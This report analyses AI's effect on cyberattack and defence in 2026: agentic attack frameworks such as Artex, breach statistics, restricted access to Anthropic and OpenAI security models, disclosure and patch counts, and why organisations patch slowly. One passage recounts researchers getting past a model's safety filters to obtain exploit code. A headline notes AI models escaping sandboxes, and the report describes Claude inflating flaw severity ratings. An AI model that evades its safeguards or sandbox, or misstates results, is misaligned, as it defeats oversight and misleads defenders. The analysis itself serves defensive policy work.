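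Attacks that earn little can still do serious damage. The WannaCry attack of 2017 locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers, caused more than $4 billion in losses and severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day. Victims paid only about $250,000, or roughly a dollar per machine. American prosecutors attributed the attack to North Korea, but its purpose remains unclear. An attacker who isn't after money, or who overestimates what victims will pay, can do great harm that the simple profit calculation would not predict.

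Attackers may also have held back for fear of provoking a government. If that explains why weak organisations escaped, cheaper attacks might not change much. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as more people become able to attack, and that attackers can't reliably predict how much damage they will do. The gang accused of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause widespread disruption, but the attack set off panic buying of petrol across the American South. Fear of retaliation might even direct criminals towards small victims, because a government that would respond forcefully to an attack on a pipeline is unlikely to do the same for a dental practice.

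### The rise in autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026, Martin reported that British officials expected an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which is compatible with the experts' observation because those attacks relied on old weaknesses.

In the later article, Martin explains that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks involving "agentic offensive frameworks". Security testers use this software to have AI agents try to break into a client's systems, and attackers had begun using it on real targets. The NCSC warned that a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, could now be found in minutes. This is close to the end of obscurity that Murphy and Stone predicted. The agency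 also found the frameworks noisy and easy to detect, as Maschmeyer's argument would suggest, but that helps only organisations that monitor their networks.

Artex is the most prominent of these frameworks. The FBI said in a November alert, reproduced in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that criminals had been using it since August or earlier. Some attackers using it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI warned that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. Its developer withdrew it in October, but copies kept circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles exposed on the internet.

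A compromise affecting ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer accounts further down the supply chain. The alert doesn't give the number that succeeded. Still, the number of attempts shows why the effort per target matters, since few human attackers would try thousands of small accounts one at a time.

Not all the victims were obviously weak. The FBI's list of affected sectors includes finance, defence and semiconductors as well as health care, and attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Martin adds that attackers reportedly used Artex to compromise the European Commission. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement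 worldwide. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had also responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

These warnings are a poor guide to how attacks are distributed. They give no rates for different kinds of organisation, and well-defended organisations are probably more likely to notice an attack and recognise the tool. For example, the FBI advises looking for the word "artex" in network traffic, which requires someone to be checking the traffic records.

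### Japan's breach reports

Japan requires businesses to report certain breaches of personal data. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a summary of recent data leaks caused by unauthorised access, gives the number of reports received each month in 2026 and the number of people affected. The table groups the months before the surge, and its last column leaves out breaches where the number of people affected was unknown.

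| Period | Reports | Reports per day | Number of people unknown | More than 100,000 people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to August | 961 | 6.3 | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 23.7% | 7.1% |

The daily rate of reports rose about fivefold between September and early October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, so Japanese businesses filed about two-thirds as many in 16 days. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the commission's figures don't show whether attackers used AI.

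Both large and small breaches increased, and the share that were large rose slightly. Reports of breaches affecting 100,000 people or fewer rose from 229 in the whole of September to 588 in early October. There is no sign of a shift towards small breaches, which one might expect if attackers had turned mainly to small organisations with few customers.

The number of people affected indicates an organisation's size only roughly, and its defences even less reliably. In October this number was also unknown for nearly a quarter of reports, enough to change the pattern. The count leaves out public bodies and the financial and telecommunications firms that report through other ministries. A client and its contractor may both report the same incident, so one break-in at a supplier with many clients could produce many reports. The companies Xinhua names, including Sony Life Insurance, the airline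 ANA and the owner of the Muji brand, are mostly large, but large companies are also the most likely to make the news.

### More attacks or weaker victims?

The evidence from autumn 2026 shows a rise in attacks but not a shift towards weaker victims. Even without such a shift, weakly defended organisations could suffer most of the additional harm. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a month on well-defended organisations, each with a 0.3% chance of success, and 100 on weakly defended ones, each with a 5% chance, as in the clinic example. The table compares a fivefold rise in attempts on both groups with the same total rise when attackers also shift towards weak targets.

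| Scenario | Attempts on strong targets | Attempts on weak targets | Breaches of strong targets | Breaches of weak targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Rise only | 500 | 500 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Rise and shift | 300 | 700 | 0.9 | 35 |

In the scenario with no shift, weak organisations suffer 20 extra breaches a month and strong ones suffer about one. The NCSC found that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. That makes this uneven pattern likely but doesn't prove it, because a generally well-defended organisation can also leave a key exposed.

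Testing whether attacks have shifted towards weakly defended organisations would require attack rates for both weakly and strongly defended ones, from before and after the rise in attacks. Britain's annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey asks businesses about their security measures and the breaches they have identified, so its data could be used to compare breach rates at businesses that install updates promptly and those that don't. But a business with poor monitoring may not know that anyone has broken in. Insurance claims would reveal some of these break-ins once the losses appeared, but only at insured organisations.

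## What does early access to the strongest models protect?

A fairly small number of companies and volunteer projects maintain code that billions of people depend on. When they use AI to fix that code, they can protect people who have never used AI. This is the main argument for giving them the strongest models before criminals get something similar.

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an encryption library. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes a flaw that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found in it. The model also wrote working attack code that would let a criminal forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A bank's customer could then land on a fake site that looked genuine. wolfSSL's developers have since released a patch, which can protect people who have never heard of the library.

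In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to use the model. For most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Giving a model to 200 such organisations could therefore help far more people than giving it to 200 hospitals. But the number of people who depend on a program is only an upper limit on how many a fix protects, because attackers would never have used most flaws against most users.

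### Giving defenders a head start

In 2025, Ee and co-authors at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described three approaches to differential access that could help defenders more than attackers. The approaches, set out in *Asymmetry by Design*, become more restrictive as a model's hacking abilities become more dangerous.

For lower-risk capabilities, a developer should "promote access" by making tools openly available and encouraging important defenders to adopt them. For medium-risk ones, it should "manage access" by controlling distribution and giving certain defenders priority. For the riskiest, it should "deny by default" and admit only selected defenders. Attackers will probably get similar capabilities eventually, so locking everyone out would waste the time defenders have to prepare.

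Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability, usually at great expense, and its wide availability. Toner argues that societies should use this time to make themselves harder to hurt, because trying to stop the spread altogether is unlikely to work. A commenter on Toner's essay added that "automation isn't automatic". Even defenders who have a newer model than their attackers need time and preparation to protect themselves.

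### Who got which model in 2026

On 5 February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme for vetted defenders. Anthropic followed on 7 April with Mythos Preview. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old, and another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

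Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed identity checks. In IAPS's terms, OpenAI was managing access, while Anthropic was close to denying it by default.

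On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters that passed hacking requests to an older, weaker model. The Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which didn't have those filters. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

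The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's filters. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if its tests are right, the order took the strongest defensive model away from its users because of abilities that anyone could get elsewhere.

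Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved their access on 26 June, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including the foreign ones. During the suspension, OpenAI upgraded its own model for vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). That would have helped security teams already approved by both companies. But DW reports that the government soon asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners too.

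By September OpenAI had broadly released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stronger restrictions alongside the model. Vetted defenders had received a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August.

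In October, Anthropic reorganised vetted users' access to its models. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which includes Mythos 5.1 and later models. Anthropic also tested how much the safeguards on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, would block in 50 security tasks. The table combines the tiers with the test results reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

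| Type of access | Intended security work | Tasks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Secure coding, with most other security work blocked | 50 |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, checking flaws | 46 |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorised attempts to break into systems | 0 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of safety systems, with the fewest safeguards | Not reported |

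The original Glasswing members moved to the last tier. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new Mythos is better at finding flaws. So by December 2026 most people could use a frontier model, but using one for serious security work still required passing a check.

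### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In the first month, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. By Anthropic's count, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, and its own scans of open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse) added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The partner figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

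These totals count flaws discovered, whether or not they were fixed. The strongest evidence of fixes comes from organisations that found flaws in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times as many patches as usual.

Open-source software is harder to repair because Anthropic has to report each flaw to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on its disclosure dashboard. The table compares the May and November figures. Coopersmith (2026) preserved some of the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The May count of candidates covers only Mythos Preview, while the November count also covers other Claude models.

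| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over the same period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three a day.

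Many candidates may not be real flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94%, but 63% of the reports that reached maintainers had not gone through this review, in some cases because maintainers asked for everything at once. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports and analysed 34. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 19 of the 34 were not vulnerabilities and that Stenberg confirmed six as low severity.

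Claude also tends to exaggerate how serious a flaw is. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

Even the number of repairs is uncertain. Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check the details against it. In November, when the dashboard showed 629 patches, Garrity found only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed. A similar mismatch in September led him to suspect that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. By September, the ledger also included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

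Companies using a weaker model on their own code patched more flaws than open-source maintainers did. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, these companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as the maintainers had patched by November on Anthropic's higher count. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing code they control. Control of the code and paid staff may matter more for getting flaws repaired than having the strongest model.

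It is also hard to tell how many attacks the repairs prevented. Of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, attackers had exploited only two by early autumn. Maintainers may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them. One of the two was in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting it by October, so finding a flaw first doesn't guarantee that every user is safe from it.

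### How long does the head start last?

Some experts doubt that restricted models gave defenders much of a head start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. The Firefox results suggest that Mythos is better. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla later found 271 with Mythos Preview, but the searches covered different versions of the browser and may have involved different amounts of effort.

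The evidence that Mythos Preview leads other models is stronger for carrying out whole attacks than for finding flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks from start to finish. If Schneier is right about finding flaws, organisations without Mythos lost little by scanning with other models, and keeping it from criminals did little to stop them finding flaws.

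In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after its April launch. OpenAI seems to have been faster. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in early August, four months after that launch, OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking abilities.

OpenAI could still restrict Astra, but nobody can reliably restrict an open-weight model, because users run it on their own hardware and can remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, though the gap varies by task. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, was one of the weaker models that identified the same flaws as Fable in June. Defenders therefore had no head start on that fairly routine work, but they probably still had one on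 harder tasks, such as combining several flaws to take full control of a machine.

Prices also fall quickly. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, while Mythos 5, which was at least comparable in most cases, cost $10 two months later. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of hacking fell at the same rate, an attack that took $10,000 of computing in April 2026 would take about $1,800 after eight months and $500 after fourteen.

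Repairs are much slower than that. Between early September and early November, maintainers patched just under four of the reported open-source flaws a day. At that rate, they would need more than three years to deal with the 4,458 still unpatched, even if Anthropic reported no more. Many of the reports are wrong or trivial, so the real task is smaller, but maintainers are still unlikely to finish within 14 months. They could fix the most dangerous flaws by then, and Anthropic prioritizes those rated high or critical.

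Once a fix is published, attackers may exploit the flaw before users install it. By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch appears before giving full details, so that users have time to update. Attackers can exploit disclosed flaws much faster than that. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

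### Who was left out

Anthropic left most organisations out because the same skills serve attackers and defenders. In May it believed that no AI developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. It therefore started with organisations whose software many others rely on. By June it had invited about 200, while estimating that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, the programme had invited at most about one in a thousand of them.

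Most of the named launch partners were American technology companies. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water, health care, communications and hardware had not been well represented, and the expansion included all five. But for most partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a rural hospital would affect far fewer, and a typical rural hospital writes little software for the model to scan.

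Partners also had to meet security requirements. These make sense, because an attacker who broke into a partner's account could use the model, but they tend to exclude the organisations with the weakest defences. The October tiers opened applications to individual researchers, but with conditions. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, Defense Access users had until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant multi-factor login. Many of the weakly defended businesses that Murphy and Stone describe have no two-factor login at all.

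Most governments had no access either. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (3 June 2026) notes that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute could use Mythos, and that Anthropic had offered the European Union access after talks. OpenAI had agreed to let the European Commission use its cyber model. Chatham House warned that most other governments and central banks lacked the information to prepare for a crisis and could come to depend on American firms for their security.

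Those countries could align with the United States or China in the hope of getting access. Chatham House cautioned that this would not guarantee them the best models in a crisis. Nine days later, the American order cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the Korean post, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some verified American organisations until October.

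A country without access to the model can still receive some of the protection. A clinic in Kenya that runs Linux can install the same fixes as one in Ohio. Anthropic's scans also found a serious flaw in DHIS2, open-source software that health ministries in many poorer countries use to collect health data. Lack of access matters more for software that only one country uses, such as a tax system written by a local contractor, because no foreign partner has much reason to check it.

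### Why defenders might gain in the long run

Over a longer period, AI may favour defenders. However, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts, expects attackers to benefit first because AI speeds up more of their work, such as looking for targets, finding flaws and deceiving staff. Defenders still have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything. They also have to protect every way in, because an attacker needs only one.

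The experts think that continuous AI-driven defence and better ways of testing and designing systems could eventually reverse this advantage. Anthropic's partners already use Mythos Preview to check software before releasing it. Attackers usually can't examine software that early, so developers can remove flaws before anyone outside the company has seen the code. AI could also help developers rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. If developers found most flaws before release, the result would resemble the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which more searching by both sides helps the defender.

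The National Academies say defenders would need sustained investment and coordination for this optimism to hold. Basic security would also have to improve across society, with better software and faster responses to threats, and organisations would need new incentives to make these changes. Restricting access to advanced models may give defenders time, but the experts doubt that restrictions can last as the technology spreads around the world.

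The experts compare the present with the late 1990s, when organisations connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to protect them. Security improved after major incidents led to safer ways of writing software, reporting rules, cyber insurance and a larger security profession, but weaknesses persisted for long periods in the meantime. The experts think AI is spreading much faster than the early internet did.

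## Why does access to a model often fail to become protection?

Suppose a software maker uses AI to find a flaw in the rural hospital's remote-access program and publishes a patch. The hospital's two IT staff must still complete six tasks before the patch protects anything.

| Step | What AI can speed up now | What the step still waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the flaw | Summarising alerts | Someone to read the summary and act |
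| Find the affected machines | Listing the software on the network | Permission to scan, and details of machines that contractors run |
| Test the patch | Writing and running tests | A realistic test system, or the supplier's approval |
| Agree downtime | Drafting the request | A manager willing to interrupt a clinical service |
| Install it | Updating ordinary laptops and servers | A technician for machines that need a visit |
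| Check that it worked | Scanning again | Time to investigate failures |

AI mostly helps with reading, searching and testing. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to patch a server, and staff spend 15 of those days waiting for a date when the imaging department can do without it. Even if AI reduced all the other work to nothing, the patch would still take 15 days.

Busy staff can easily skip checking that a patch worked, because the job looks finished once they have sent it out. In *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027*, Lojo (2026) advises IT teams to verify a fix before closing the ticket.

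### Two failures in 2017

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft patched the flaw that WannaCry would use to spread. The attack began on 12 May, 59 days later. Britain's National Health Service had sent alerts about the flaw, but the infected hospitals had not installed the free patch. Most of the health service computers that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported.

Equifax failed at an earlier step, finding the systems that needed a patch. In March 2017 its security team circulated a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a component of many web applications, and told staff to install the patch within 48 hours. Staff overlooked one vulnerable application, and a scan the following week missed it too. Attackers got in through it that May. An audit in 2015 had already found that the company lacked a complete list of its systems.

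An AI tool that kept such a list, as Murphy and Stone suggest, would probably have helped Equifax more than the hospitals. But Equifax's managers had known for two years that the list was missing, and a tool may not change much if it reports a problem to people who have already ignored one report of it.

### How long patching takes

Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a report by the credit rating agency Moody's, described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). A hospital that took 87 days to patch would have remained vulnerable to WannaCry for four weeks after the attack began.

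Verizon's annual study of data breaches found a shorter median time to fix a flaw, 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws they fully fixed.

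Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with data, reports a median patching time of just nine days in Abbasi (2026), *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Qualys appears to count each flaw on each machine separately, whereas Verizon seems to measure the time until an organisation has patched the flaw everywhere. A hospital could patch 80 of its 100 servers within nine days but not reach the last one until the sixth week, and attackers could exploit the flaw on that server in the meantime.

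The nine-day median held steady in 2025, so staff were probably working no more slowly, but they had more to do. Machine-level cases in the Qualys data grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024. Abbasi concludes that no amount of extra staff or tools will close the gap without automated repair. Qualys sells security software, and its figures also support a less pessimistic conclusion. At the start of the period, 31 million of the 68.7 million cases, or 45%, were open after 28 days. The open share fell over the four years, although the number of open cases rose about sixfold.

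Organisations in Verizon's study were already patching more slowly before Project Glasswing added thousands of flaws to those they had to fix. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the study's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so those searches don't explain the slowdown.

### How soon attackers arrive

In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that exploitation came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*).

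Patching still protects an organisation from later attackers, even when the average is negative. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull an average down a long way. Mandiant's three most exploited flaws of 2025 were all in use before a patch existed, but more groups began exploiting two of them, in SAP and Microsoft products, after the patch came out.

In one recent campaign, schools had only a few days to react. On 31 August 2026, one person set a few hundred AI agents to work on a print-management program that many schools and offices use. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investors' newsletter, reports that the agents built a test lab and wrote attack code for two flaws disclosed four days earlier. They broke into their first real victim in under four hours, and the next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security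 company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, about half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so restricting frontier models would not have stopped them.

The number of flaws that need this kind of urgency is still fairly small. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024. In Verizon's study, the median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's catalogue to patch during the year. But one flaw can affect hundreds of machines, and taking each one offline may require somebody's permission.

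### When only the attacker speeds up

The consultancy McKinsey estimates that attackers now exploit critical flaws within hours of disclosure, down from roughly three weeks as recently as 2025 (Neely, 2026, *Hours, not weeks*, McKinsey & Company). That starting point is much slower than Mandiant's, probably because the two firms measure different sets of flaws. The table uses McKinsey's estimate to show what happens when attackers get faster and defenders don't. It assumes that the patch is released on the day the flaw is disclosed, and counts the days on which attackers can use the flaw against an organisation that hasn't installed the patch.

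| Days to install the patch | Attacks start 21 days after the patch | Attacks start 1 day after | Attacks start 7 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 14 | 0 | 13 | 21 |
| 43 | 22 | 42 | 50 |
| 87 | 66 | 86 | 94 |

An organisation that takes 43 days to patch is now exposed for nearly twice as long as before, even though it patches no more slowly. It would have to finish patching by day 23 to get back to 22 days of exposure. The slowest organisation's exposure grows by only about 30%, because it was already exposed for most of the time. The change is biggest for reasonably careful organisations, because patching within two weeks used to avoid the attack altogether and now leaves them exposed for 13 days.

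Attackers can't gain much more from speed alone, because going from one day to one hour would add less than a day to any of these figures. Nearly all the remaining exposure after a patch is released is therefore due to the defender's delay. But if cheaper attacks lead to more attempts, each day of delay becomes more dangerous.

### Why defenders can't simply automate

Britain's NCSC argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI agents much more freely than defenders can. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive ..." "Political" here refers to problems of money, authority and blame inside an organisation.

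Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal, because the attack code either works or doesn't. The agent can keep trying, and a failed attempt usually has little consequence. Defenders often get no such signal. For example, a firewall rule that will prevent an attack next month looks the same today as one that does nothing.

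Defenders also have to act on the live systems they are trying to protect. If a patch takes down the network that staff use to log in from home, it causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it, and thinks some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence if both stopped the company's IT.

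He suggests starting defensive AI with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and judging any automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those tests, a hospital could let AI update reception laptops overnight long before it let AI change ventilator settings.

### Which obstacles could AI reduce?

Some political problems are partly problems of missing information. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats the NCSC's example of a firewall change that stalls because nobody is certain what it might break. AI could search months of traffic records and list the programs that use the connection. It could also copy a server and try a patch there first, much as the agents in the August campaign built a test lab for the print software, though an imaging machine is much harder to copy than a print server.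 A manager with evidence from these searches and tests, and a rehearsed way to undo the change, has less to fear from approving it.

Organisations might also use AI agents to patch other companies' software without waiting for the vendor, as Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron speculate in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025). They acknowledge that this would raise questions about whether the patch is correct and who is liable if it isn't. For a hospital, getting legal advice on those questions could use up the time saved by not waiting.

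Limited budgets and the risk of blame look hard for AI to overcome. AI can write a persuasive budget request for a new server, but a hospital's board may still prefer to hire a nurse. If an automated change stops the laboratory from working, the manager who approved the tool will have to explain the failure.

Organisations can settle some questions of authority without AI. Neely retells a case from McKinsey's article in which a critical flaw stayed unpatched for 11 days because no team could override a freeze on changes to live systems. McKinsey recommends a small response team, with one person authorised in advance to bypass the normal approvals during a confirmed attack. Heaton makes a similar point about small firms, where a director could take just an afternoon to approve a time for patching.

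There is some evidence that the way patching is organised makes a difference. Verizon's researchers wondered whether the Qualys data showed a limit on how fast patching can be when it depends on human decisions and approvals. Yet according to Abbasi, a minority of organisations consistently do better by patching flaws that look likely to attract attackers before CISA adds them to its catalogue. Qualys recorded 63.7 million of these early repairs in 2025, 30% more than in 2024, though their share of all cases fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. These organisations may have more money and better staff, so the figures don't prove that others could copy them.

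The maxim therefore seems roughly right about who has to make the decision, but it seems to overstate how long that must take. AI could reduce the doubt that makes managers hesitate, but it would help much less in an organisation that already knows what to fix and has no staff to do it.

### Hospitals, water, schools and councils

In BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an official from GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, described the biggest emerging risk as a divide between organisations that can adopt AI defensively and those that can't. Many public services are at risk of being in the second group, for reasons particular to them.

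Hospitals never close, so every hour of downtime affects some patient. Manufacturers often control the software in scanners and infusion pumps, and hospital staff may have to wait for their approval before installing anything. An AI tool can identify a flaw on the first day without shortening that wait.

Water utilities depend on industrial control systems, the equipment that opens valves and doses chemicals. According to the GCHQ interview, many such systems were not originally designed with security in mind. Utilities keep them for decades, and some old controllers can crash when a security scan sends them unexpected messages. AI makes it easy to find vulnerable machines on an office network, but searching for them on a utility's control network can interrupt the water supply.

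Schools can take systems offline during their long holidays, but attackers don't wait for the holidays. Attackers in the August campaign began breaking into organisations in large numbers on 1 September, around the time many schools reopen and their IT staff are setting up accounts and laptops. A school that planned to patch its print server in the next holiday would have done so much too late.

Local councils run housing, benefits, libraries and elections, often on separate systems from different suppliers. Each patch can need a different department's agreement, and replacing an old system can require a public tender. Voters also notice a closed library sooner than an outdated server. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (November 2026) warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses.

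### Why governments lag

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI. Its paper *The AI Adoption Gap* recommends hiring more technical experts, simplifying the purchase of AI and cloud services, and modernising the government's computers and data. These recommendations suggest the main causes of the lag are much the same as in a hospital or council.

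Slow adoption by government could have wider consequences, because other organisations rely on the government in a crisis. Forethought fears that a government without advanced AI would be unable to respond effectively to the most serious dangers from AI, and that democratic oversight would fall behind the technological power of other groups. Delay also makes agencies more likely to rush their adoption of AI once a crisis arrives.

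Forethought also sees dangers in adopting AI too quickly. Agencies could deploy unsafe systems, and somebody could exploit the technology to undermine the government's independence. It therefore favours measures that help with both slow and hasty adoption. An agency with its own AI experts, for example, can adopt useful tools sooner and is better at spotting bad ones.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Some specialist parts of government, including Britain's AI Security Institute, got the strongest models before most companies did. The NCSC said government teams were finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. Ordinary agencies seem further behind. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reported in March that companies were slowly adopting AI agents, while government agencies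 faced privacy and compliance hurdles in putting AI tools on their systems. That fits Forethought's account but doesn't show how large the gap is or whether it has grown.

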